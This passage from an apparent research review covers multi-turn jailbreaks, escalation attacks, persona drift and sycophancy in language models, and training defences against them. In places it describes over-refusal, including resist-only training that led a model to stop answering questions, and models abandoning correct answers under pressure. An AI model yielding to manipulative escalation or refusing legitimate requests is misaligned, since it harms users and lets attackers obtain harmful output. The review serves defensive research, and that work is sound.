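In a smaller analysis, Geng and colleagues removed from the reading material the sentences most closely related to each political question. The shift didn't reliably disappear. With one set of texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the questions both with the full texts and without the 200 most relevant sentences. The general slant of the text may therefore matter more than any particular argument in it. If so, refuting individual arguments, as McGuire's texts did, would miss part of the cause.

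### Drift away from the assistant persona

Post-training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant, but the model can still write as many other characters. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Llama 2 drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. The paper discusses the view that developers never fully specify the assistant character and that the model therefore fills the gaps with patterns from its training text.

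In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift inside three open models. They recorded each model's activity while it answered as itself and while it played 275 other roles. They used the difference between the two averages as an axis from assistant to non-assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the model's own nature.

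When a first turn had pushed a model further from the assistant end of the axis, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question in the second turn, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. To prevent this movement, the researchers kept the model's activity within its usual range on the axis. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

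However, drift does not seem to build up steadily. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A model that has drifted may therefore return to its assistant role once the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. Drift is a plausible cause of yielding when a user is distressed or wants the model to play a character. It is a weaker explanation for escalation attacks that use calm, factual questions, because such questions tend to keep a model in its assistant role.

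### Is it only repetition?

Attack success rates rise with the number of attempts, so repetition alone could in principle produce the whole gap for the hardened Llama model. If every attempt had a 3.8% chance of success, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be $1-0.962^{20}$, or about 54%. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate, with ten turns plus ten retries, which allow about 20 messages.

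The calculation depends on every goal being equally easy to reach. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request $i$ its own success probability $\theta_i$. For $m$ requests, the expected success rate after $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

One model might have a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while another always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time against either model. After ten attempts, at least one has succeeded on about 40% of requests to the first model, but still only 5% of requests to the second. *The Great Pretender* (2026) suggests also counting the requests on which every attempt succeeds, which would expose the second model's weakness. Without such data for the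 hardened Llama model, nobody can tell how much of its gap is due to repetition.

*MT-JailBench* gives some support to the view that multi-turn attacks work only because they get more attempts. When five such attacks were given the same number of turns and retries, some of them lost much of their advantage. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do as well as elaborate methods for inventing new ones. But the benchmark compares multi-turn attacks only with each other, so it cannot show that they are no better than repeated single requests. It also found that the way an attacker writes its messages accounts for most of the difference between attacks, which would be surprising if only the number of attempts mattered.

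Chance also cannot explain why the same reply looked less harmful in the model's internal representations when more of the conversation came before it. Repetition probably inflates the published advantage of multi-turn attacks, perhaps by a lot, but the conversation history also has some effect of its own.

### How gradual is the yielding?

It isn't clear that pressure builds up over a conversation, making a model more likely to give way at each turn than at the one before. Tan and colleagues found that many answers flip at the first persuasive turn. The longer conversations in *SPINE* don't clearly show a build-up either. If the chance of giving in stayed the same at every turn, the rates at turn 5 would lead to 97% by turn 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is what Tang and colleagues observed. For GPT-5.6 Terra they would lead to 76%, but the observed rate was 65%.

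In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 escalation attacks against four open models, with a limit of eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. If the chance of success were the same on every turn, with the same overall success rate, the average would be about 3.7.

These comparisons can't rule out a build-up. Models give up their weak answers first, so pressure could be rising on each of the stronger answers that remain while the overall rate stays level. Ozmen and Majumdar also found that the early turns of a conversation partly predict how it will end. Their classifier at first separated successful from failed attacks almost perfectly, but mainly because failed attacks used up all their turns. With length equalised at six turns, it ranked a random success above a random failure 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It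 also beat guessing when given only the first two turns.

A model's stated opinions and its behaviour may also change at different rates. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, models' stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their choices when using tools kept changing in later rounds. A test that stops after two or three turns could therefore catch most changes of opinion but miss later changes in behaviour.

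### What training would have to change

If models give way because they have learned to agree, developers need to change the supervised examples as well as the preference data. Removing obvious flattery may not be enough, because seemingly neutral data can pass the tendency on. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing preference training so that it cannot increase agreement with the user's stated view. Practice conversations could also help if they teach a model to weigh the user's reasons against its own certainty, rather than merely strengthening its preference for its original answer.

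To remedy shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues propose training on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. This made their models more resistant to several common attacks. The order of training also matters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged programme suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO over the whole reply, including well past the opening. The conversational equivalent of Qi and colleagues' examples would train a model to refuse the fifth request after helping with the first four.

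The effect of conversation history suggests training on whole conversations, because protection learned from single requests carried over poorly to conversations. Who wrote the earlier replies mattered little, so developers might be able to use recorded conversations with other models. They would also need harmless conversations of similar length and subject, or the model could learn to treat any long discussion of a sensitive topic as an attack.

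Training against persona drift should include examples from the settings where it occurs, such as emotional conversations, rather than more refusals of technical requests. Lu and colleagues instead limited the model's internal activity, which needs no further training.

Developers have to meet a much stricter target when an attacker can try repeatedly. To keep an attacker with 20 independent attempts below a 10% chance of success, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.5%. Training that halved a 3.8% rate would still leave the attacker with a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so developers may also need to limit the number of attempts.

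## Can a model learn to resist misleading persuasion and still accept correction?

If the model keeps its answer in every training conversation, the simplest thing for it to learn is never to change an answer. Researchers have therefore begun to train models on corrective persuasion as well as misleading persuasion. This can make a model better at telling the two apart, as well as changing how readily it revises its answers overall, but it works best where the model can already recognise the right answer.

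### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT) in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Two small language models generate the practice conversations by discussing trivia questions whose answers the researchers know. Each model first answers alone, because the second model tends to copy the first model's answer if it sees it.

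The models then take turns as persuader and persuadee. The persuader writes three alternative replies, one arguing from logic, one appealing to emotion and one claiming credibility. The persuadee writes two, one when instructed to agree and one when instructed to stand firm. Each reply starts its own branch, forming a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

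The score of a reply $y$ is its own correctness plus the scores of the replies that directly follow it:

$$s(y)=\mathrm{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in C(y)}s(y')$$

Here $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C(y)$ is the set of replies directly after $y$. In this invented tree, the models discuss which planet is the hottest:

| Turn | Reply | Answer | Own point | Points from below | Score |
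|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First model | Venus | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Second model | Mercury | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | First model, told to stand firm | Venus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | First model, told to agree | Mercury | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Second model, logic | Venus | 1 | – | 1 |
| 4 | Second model, emotion | Mercury | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | Second model, credibility | Mercury | 0 | – | 0 |

All three replies in turn 4 continue from the firm reply, because the other branch ended when the models agreed on Mercury. The firm reply scores 2 and the reply that gave in scores 0, so they form a preference pair in which the firm reply is preferred and the first two turns are the prompt.

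The formula can score stubbornness above accepting a correction when the first model starts with the wrong answer. Suppose it had said Mercury and the second model had said Venus. Accepting the correction would score 1 and end the branch. Insisting on Mercury would score nothing by itself, but its total would reach 3 if the second model then repeated Venus in all three of its replies. Averaging the later scores instead of adding them would avoid this. Such pairs were probably not common enough to do much damage, since both Llama models the researchers trained became better at accepting corrections.

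Another language model removes pairs whose answers differ only in wording. Examples of resistance outnumber examples of acceptance, so the researchers discard the surplus to balance them. They first fine-tune a model on the preferred replies, then train it on the pairs with DPO. They train three models this way, including one with 70 billion parameters, much larger than the two that wrote the conversations.

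That model, Llama-3.1-70B, became much harder to mislead after PBT. In a test where an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds, the rate at which it adopted the misinformation fell from 60.82% to 22.69%. Training only on resistance lowered the rate further, to 15.13%, but in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all, and its average accuracy on trivia before any challenge fell from 73.10% to 43.87%.

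Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also built a balanced test in which half the conversations push the model from a right answer toward a wrong one and half do the reverse. Average accuracy across the three models was 48.87% before PBT and 63.88% after it. Llama-3.1-70B kept 80.41% of its right answers, up from 54.52%, and accepted 68.72% of corrections, up from 61.50%. By the signal detection formulas, its $d'$ rose from about 0.41 to 1.34 while its criterion moved only from 0.09 to −0.18, so most of the gain was in discrimination. The smallest model, Mistral-7B, kept twice as many right answers as before but accepted fewer corrections, 59.23%, down from 65.60%. The test conversations came from the same tree procedure as the training data, so these figures may overstate how well the models would do with real users.

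### What the trained model compares

The researchers also tried to predict when the trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers, using six features that included how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative had a significant effect, and those two features alone predicted 95.91% of its decisions. The model therefore seems to compare the two answers and adopt the more plausible one.

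This works as long as plausible answers tend to be true, but it doesn't protect against a falsehood that the model rates as more plausible than the truth. The misinformation test included questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common false beliefs. On these questions, PBT raised the rate at which Mistral-7B adopted misinformation from 31.12% to 55.22%. The rate also rose for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32.79% to 44.83%, though that model's results varied a lot between runs. It fell for Llama-3.1-70B, from 38.47% to 27.54%. These results would make sense if the training taught models to rely on their own knowledge and the largest model had the most of it.

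PBT also helped when the persuasion was unscripted. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B debate trivia questions with an 8B model that had not been through PBT. When the larger model had not been through PBT either and spoke first, the pair lost 82.1% of the larger model's lead over the smaller one. When the larger model had been through PBT, the loss was 17.8%.

### Resist-only and balanced training on knowledge and safety questions

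Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o resists persuasion more on safety questions than on knowledge questions, but is worse at distinguishing misleading persuasion from valid correction. They also tried to train a better balance between resisting the first and accepting the second. In their test, DuET-PD (Dual Evaluation for Trust in Persuasive Dialogues), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. Over the next three turns, it receives messages supporting a plausible wrong option if its answer was right, or the right option if its answer was wrong. The messages use evidence, logic, endorsements or emotion, or simply repeat the claim. After each turn, the model answers the original question again, but this check is left out of the conversation history.

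The experiment compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first was the unmodified model, and the second had a prompt telling it to weigh evidence carefully, accept correct information and resist incorrect information. The third was trained with resist-only DPO, which uses pairs that reward refuting misleading messages. The fourth was trained with Holistic DPO, which adds pairs that reward accepting corrective messages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred replies for both kinds of training.

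The table shows the results after three turns. The difference is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers flipped, and $d'$ is calculated from the same two rates.

| Questions | Version | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers corrected | Difference | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Baseline | 96.65% | 98.74% | 2.09 | 0.41 |
| Knowledge | Cautious prompt | 94.77% | 98.60% | 3.83 | 0.57 |
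| Knowledge | Resist-only DPO | 6.57% | 14.35% | 7.78 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge | Holistic DPO | 73.54% | 89.44% | 15.90 | 0.62 |
| Safety | Baseline | 94.16% | 71.65% | −22.51 | −1.00 |
| Safety | Cautious prompt | 81.05% | 87.34% | 6.29 | 0.26 |
| Safety | Resist-only DPO | 0.67% | 1.22% | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Safety | Holistic DPO | 13.98% | 70.33% | 56.35 | 1.62 |

Resist-only training almost eliminated wrong flips on safety questions, but it also almost eliminated the model's willingness to accept corrections. Holistic DPO kept nearly all of the baseline's willingness to accept corrections on safety questions and cut wrong flips from 94.16% to 13.98%.

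Holistic DPO was much less successful on knowledge questions, where 73.54% of right answers still flipped. The difference of about 16 points overstates the improvement in discrimination. The baseline changed almost every answer, which left little room for a gap between its two rates, and a general lean toward resisting would widen that gap without improving discrimination. Measured by $d'$, which accounts for this, Holistic DPO was only slightly better than the cautious prompt.

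The contrast may come from what the model learned about the questions themselves. Holistic DPO raised its accuracy before any persuasion from 72.03% to 88.98% on safety questions, but left it at about 37% on knowledge questions. Safe answers probably have a good deal in common, so training on some safety questions can help a model recognise the safe option in others, whereas learning the answer to a law question does not help with one in chemistry.

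Misleading and corrective messages both began by asserting that a particular option was the correct answer, and the repetition messages contained nothing else. A model could therefore tell a true assertion from a false one only by judging the option itself.

As with GPT-4o, the two rates are measured on different questions, so part of the difference may reflect how sure the model was of its first answers. Training also changes which questions the model first gets right or wrong. Of the roughly 473 safety questions in the test set, the baseline first got about 132 wrong, and the model trained with Holistic DPO about 52. A cleaner experiment would supply the model's first answer, right in one copy of each question and wrong in another, and then push the model toward the other answer in each copy.

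### Training models to name the tactic

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested a form of fine-tuning that is closer to the technique-based inoculation researchers have tried on people. They collected cases in which a model answered a yes-or-no question correctly and then changed its answer within four persuasive turns. For each of six models, they used 400 cases for training and 100 for testing. They trained the models to name the persuasion tactic and keep the original answer. For comparison, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, to tell the models without this fine-tuning to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments.

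The table shows robustness, the share of test cases in which the model did not go from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | No intervention | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

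Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to persuade but had practically no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The training method may explain part of this difference. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service but trained the open models with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. The method can't explain the whole difference, because QLoRA training improved Mistral-7B by more than 40 points.

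The system prompt alone produced most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, and more in the two Llama models. Where fine-tuning was clearly better, it led by only four to seven points. That lead also depended on the test format. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B to state its confidence with each answer, its robustness was 51.2% after fine-tuning and 71.1% with the prompt alone.

The study did not test whether the models would still accept a correction. Every training example paired persuasion with a refusal to change position, so a model could fit the data by treating all disagreement as a manipulation tactic. The 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and the 95.0% achieved with the prompt show strong resistance, but they don't measure whether a model can tell misleading persuasion from a valid correction.

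### Separating pressure from evidence

A model should give more weight to a good reason than to a bare objection. Unlike DuET-PD, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, using four open models. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. When a model had answered wrongly, the model received a note with evidence for the right answer.

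They then used DPO to teach the models to resist the pressure, to accept the evidence, or to do both. Training against pressure alone often backfired. On a set of fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 points but also lowered its acceptance of the evidence notes by 53.7 points. Training on both kinds of example avoided most of that damage, reducing yielding by 26.4 points and raising acceptance by 0.9 points.

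Joint training was less reliable across the whole experiment, failing to improve both behaviours together in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B was the hardest case. It yielded to pressure only 17.1% of the time before training, and the examples meant to make it resist increased its yielding on all four question sets.

Yielding under pressure and updating on evidence seem to depend on many of the same units within a model. Ma and colleagues ranked the units in each model by how much they contributed to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA questions, the two top-50 lists had 32 to 45 units in common, depending on the model. If the behaviours do share these units, training that weakens one will tend to weaken the other unless the training examples distinguish between them.

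The trade-off also appears in more recent commercial models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a suggested answer to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion would have corrected a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes it look much less sycophantic. But it also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers added prompts against sycophancy, each model deferred less to both users and trustworthy sources.

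They also deleted 1,000 weights, out of billions, from each of two open models, choosing those that contributed most to agreeing with mistaken users. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources. A developer who checks only for general loss of ability would probably miss this side effect.

### Training a model to argue against itself

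The most promising recent method is Self-Disagreement, which *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) introduced. A model answers a question and then, in a separate context, makes the strongest case it can against that answer, whether or not the answer is right. Back in its first role, the model judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct and gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers and the judgment but not the objection, so the model gains nothing by writing weak objections.

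Leaving out penalties for badly formatted replies, the reward is

$$R=\beta c_S+0.4\,c_v+c_T-0.5\,\mathrm{cap}-0.5\,\mathrm{stub}$$

The terms $c_T$, $c_S$ and $c_v$ are 1 when the first answer, the final answer and the ruling, respectively, are correct, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mathrm{cap}$ is 1 if the model gives up a right answer, and $\mathrm{stub}$ is 1 if it stays wrong after a correct objection. The factor $\beta$ is 2 when both the first answer and the objection's answer are wrong, and 1 otherwise.

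If the model's first answer is right and the objection is false, the model earns 2.4 points for judging the objection correctly and keeping its answer, and 0.5 for believing the objection and changing its answer. If the first answer is wrong and the objection is correct, the model earns 1.4 for changing its answer and −0.5 for refusing to. The right decision earns 1.9 points more than the wrong one in both cases, so the reward itself does not favour keeping an answer over changing it.

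The researchers tested two trained models on 327 questions, with objections from 17 models ranging from small open ones to frontier systems:

| Model | Right answers kept | Valid corrections accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 1.30 | −0.57 |
| Gemma-2 9B before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-2 9B after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 1.39 | −0.56 |

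Both models got better at telling valid corrections from misleading objections, but their response bias changed more, shifting from yielding toward resisting. After training, almost half of valid corrections failed. Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether this shift alone could explain the higher final accuracy. They biased the untrained Gemma model toward its first answers until it switched as rarely as the trained one, then gave both the same objections from two outside models. The untrained model still scored 7.5 points lower with one set of objections and 4.4 points lower with the other, so some of the benefit comes from better decisions about when to keep an answer.

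Other kinds of training did much less. Reinforcement learning on first answers alone made the models slightly more accurate but no better at handling objections. Practice against objections unrelated to the model's answer gave Qwen3-8B between a third and a half of the full benefit. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having to judge a specific argument, which supports including reasons in practice conversations.

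The evidence covers only one objection per question, on questions with one checkable answer, and the models are small by current standards. A user who keeps pressing for 25 turns, like the one in *SPINE*, might still get the model to give in.

### Yielding only to the truth

Developers would like a model that yields exactly when the user is right. No training method can guarantee this, because the model has to decide without knowing who is right. Bayes' rule shows how far a well-informed decision could go. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to its own answer being right and the rest to the user's. After an objection $o$, the odds in favour of its own answer should be

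$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\Pr(o\mid\text{model right})}{\Pr(o\mid\text{model wrong})}$$

A model that is 80% sure of its answer has odds of 4 to 1 that it is right, so it should switch only if the objection is more than four times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. A detailed, checkable correction may meet that threshold. But a skilled manipulator can make a false objection look just like an honest one. The objection is then equally likely whether the model is right or wrong, and the model must rely on what it already knew. If it had no idea which answer was right, it can't do better than chance.

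A model can tell correction from deception on an unfamiliar topic only if the two look different, for example because honest users give better evidence. Training can still help, because the answers models keep under pressure are not always high-confidence ones and because models have more knowledge than they use at first. But balanced training cannot supply a missing fact, which may be why Holistic DPO helped so little on knowledge questions.

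Most of these studies count a change of answer as good if the new answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues argue that the change should instead be judged by the evidence available at the time. By this standard, a model behaves reasonably when it follows a reliable textbook that contains a rare error, but not when it accepts an unsupported guess that turns out to be true. Training that scores only whether answers are correct would reward accepting the guess and penalise trusting the textbook.

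Judging by the kind of evidence makes the task easier but leaves a different weakness. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models mark which parts of a prompt were user pressure and which were relevant information. The researchers then reduced the influence of the pressure and increased that of the information, without further training. Averaged over five models, this lowered the rate of following user pressure by 18.8 points compared with the best alternative method. But the conflicting information in their test was deliberately false, and following it counted as success. The method separates assertion from information, so a manipulator could still mislead a model by presenting a falsehood as a reference note.

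A model can work out some of the missing knowledge itself if it has room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models' answers by expressing doubt without adding any information. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The extra corrections must have come from the model's own reasoning, so practice conversations with very short replies could train a model to keep or change its answer without working out whether that answer is right.

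Lee also measured how much a model would benefit from knowing more reliably whether its answers are right. The experiment used the model's internal activity to estimate whether its first answer was right, and strengthened its tendency to keep that answer only when the estimate was favorable. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the estimate ranked the right one higher 81% of the time. Accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose by at most 0.4 points, whereas the same intervention would have added 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

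The balance a developer should aim for depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned after a challenge and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, then the challenge changes accuracy by

$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

Challenges improve accuracy only if $c/k$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that is right half the time only needs to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. A model that is right 90% of the time needs to be more than nine times as likely. The formula applies when users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. Honest users probably challenge wrong answers more often, which favours a model that changes its answer when challenged, while a manipulator challenges only right answers.

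## How are models trained on recorded escalation attacks, and how much does it help?

An escalation attack moves through a series of acceptable requests to one that is forbidden however the user arrived at it. The model has to notice that shift, whereas in a factual dispute it has to work out who is right. Researchers have mostly tried to teach this by taking recorded attacks in which a model gave way, replacing the harmful reply with a better one and training on the result. This usually lowers attack success rates a lot when the test attacks resemble the recorded ones. How well it protects against other attacks is much less certain, because most tests use attacks that do not adapt to the trained model.

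### From a recorded attack to a trained model

Developers first need attack conversations. People can write them, but other models do it faster. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) combined 40 conversation templates with 1,400 harmful goals to make 56,000 conversations. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used several models together to plan an attack, write the messages, score each reply and rewrite messages that made no progress. Some methods skip this step. The one in *TRACE* (2026), for example, trains on single requests and uses multi-turn attacks only for testing.

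Conversations from one generator tend to share a style, and a model trained on them may learn to refuse the style rather than the request. Recorded attacks also exploit the weaknesses of the model they were recorded against, which the model being trained may not share. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, generated attacks against Llama-3-8B and used them to train three models. The attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 5.5% for the larger Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from a different developer. Unsuitable training settings could also explain the weak result for Qwen. Ma and colleagues, who built a defence called ShallowDefend, found that four rival methods had no effect on Qwen3-8B until they changed the settings that had worked for Llama.

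The next step is to mark the turn at which the model should stop helping. Yan and colleagues mark risky earlier turns as well as the turn with the harmful reply, which is the simplest choice, because the model may already have supplied most of the forbidden material by then. Their attacker explores many branches of each conversation. For each message, they divide the number of successful continuations by the number tried, and they mark the message as risky if the ratio passes a threshold. If 12 of 20 continuations succeeded, for example, the ratio would be 0.6.

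This finds turning points without anyone reading the conversations, but the ratio depends on what happens later. A harmless question about history could get a high ratio only because the model fails two turns afterwards. Training the model to answer that question more cautiously would teach it to over-refuse.

Each recorded attack also needs a desired reply for the model to learn from. Rahman and colleagues replaced harmful replies with refusals, while Yan and colleagues had the model reflect on its own reply and rewrite it. Borrowing replies from another model is convenient but can pass on that model's weaknesses. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist users' wrong suggestions, using replies from the much older GPT-3.5. Gemini's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%,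 compared with 89.1% when it trained on its own replies. The age of the source seems to matter, because in training against jailbreaks, replies from a model one generation older lowered the score by less than two points compared with fresh ones.

Developers then mix in ordinary conversations, because without them a model could get a perfect training score by refusing everything. Rahman and colleagues used one ordinary conversation for every two attacks. Ma and colleagues used equal numbers and matched the ordinary conversations to the attacks in form and length, so that the model could not identify an attack by its length. When they increased the share of attacks, the model resisted human-written attacks better, but over-refusal rose steeply. Increasing the share of ordinary conversations reduced over-refusal only a little. Conversations matched in form and length can still differ in subject,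 so a model might still learn to refuse whole topics.

After training, developers test the model on attacks they left out, which can have new goals, new methods or both. New goals alone make an easy test, especially when the attacks are built from templates, because a model that recognises the template can refuse without understanding the request. Ma and colleagues used different goals for training and testing, and also tested the model on three sets of attacks whose methods were absent from training.

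### Supervised examples and preference pairs

In 2024, the researchers who developed an attack called ActorAttack released SafeMTData, an early set of multi-turn safety conversations. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on it, and ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4%. They also released their own dataset, XGuard-Train, with 30,000 conversations built from 10,000 harmful goals. They describe it as 20 times larger than SafeMTData, which implies that SafeMTData has about 1,500 conversations. Conversations in both datasets average about five turns.

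To compare the two, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary chat alone, on ordinary chat with SafeMTData, and on ordinary chat with 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. These are the attack success rates:

| Training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 44.0% | 80.5% |
| With SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% |

Each dataset protected best against the attack that had generated it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData fits ActorAttack too closely, but XGuard-Train could equally be said to fit X-Teaming too closely. XGuard-Train gave better protection on average, but it also supplied roughly nine times as many attack conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

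Attack success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. When Rahman and colleagues ran X-Teaming with more plans, more rewrites and longer conversations, it succeeded 93.7% of the time against the model trained on SafeMTData and 52.2% against the one trained on XGuard-Train.

Other defences use DPO on pairs of safe and harmful replies. Jiang and colleagues' defence, Red Queen Guard, uses pairs built from their templated conversations. A different paper titled *TRACE* (2026), on evaluating models in adversarial conversations, reports that the set has 11,200 pairs, with safe replies written by Llama-3.1-405B. Jiang and colleagues' attack succeeded between 19.8% and 82.1% of the time against ten models without this training, and they report that the defence reduced the success rate to below 1%. The conversations come from only 40 templates, so the low rate is weak evidence that the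 defence protects against attacks with a different storyline.

MUSE-D, the defence that Yan and colleagues built from their attacks, trains on preference pairs from risky middle turns as well as from the final turn. For Llama-3-8B, standard DPO lowered the success rate of their own attack from 36.0% to 3.5%, and MUSE-D lowered it to 1.5%. The turn-level pairs helped Qwen2.5-7B more. ActorAttack succeeded against it 57.0% of the time before training, 38.5% after standard DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also found that training on risky middle turns together with the harmful final turn lowered attack success more than training without the middle turns.

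### Which turns should earn the reward?

Reinforcement learning also raises the problem of credit assignment. A conversation has one outcome but several replies, so the developer has to decide which replies get credit or blame for that outcome.

Take an invented tutoring model that may help pupils with their essays but must not write graded work for them. A pupil works toward a finished essay in five turns. The model helps with the first three requests, wrongly writes the opening paragraph in the fourth turn, and declines to write the rest in the fifth. The last three columns show what each reply would earn under three ways of assigning reward:

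| Turn | The pupil asks for | Right response | What the model does | Last turn only | Each turn judged separately | Outcome copied to every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causes of the French Revolution | Help | Helps | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Help choosing an argument | Help | Helps | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Comments on an outline | Help | Helps | – | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | An opening paragraph | Decline and coach | Writes it | – | 0 | 1 |
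| 5 | The rest of the essay | Decline | Declines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the last turn counts toward the reward, the model learns to decline the fifth request even after it has written the opening, but it learns nothing directly about the fourth turn. Judging each turn separately would fix this, but most of the reward would then come from easy turns. A model that always helps would average 0.6 on this conversation despite writing the whole essay, compared with 0.4 for a model that always declines. Rewarding every turn according to the final outcome is worse still, because it rewards the model for writing the opening paragraph.

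Rewarding only the last turn has the opposite weakness, because a model that declines everything, including the question about the French Revolution, earns the full reward. To correct this, the training data must include ordinary conversations. If half the training conversations end in a request the model should grant, always declining and always helping each earn 0.5 on average, and the model has to tell the two kinds of ending apart to do better. Even then, the reward doesn't directly discourage it from declining the early, harmless requests in a conversation that later becomes an attack.

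Judging each turn separately also requires a correct label for every turn. Labeling the whole conversation is much easier, since the developer already knows whether it started from a forbidden goal.

### Looking ahead to later turns

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give middle turns credit in *MTSA* according to how the conversation ends. They take two possible replies at the same turn, continue the conversation from each to its end, and score the two endings. Suppose that at the fourth turn, six out of ten continuations end in a finished essay if the model writes the opening paragraph, but only one out of ten does if it coaches the pupil. If an ending without an essay scores 1 and an ending with one scores 0, writing the paragraph averages 0.4 and coaching averages 0.9. Coaching therefore gets 0.5 more credit, although neither reply completes the essay.

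For a conversation so far $s$ and two replies $r$ and $r'$, training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-\left[R(e)-R(e')\right]\right)^2$$

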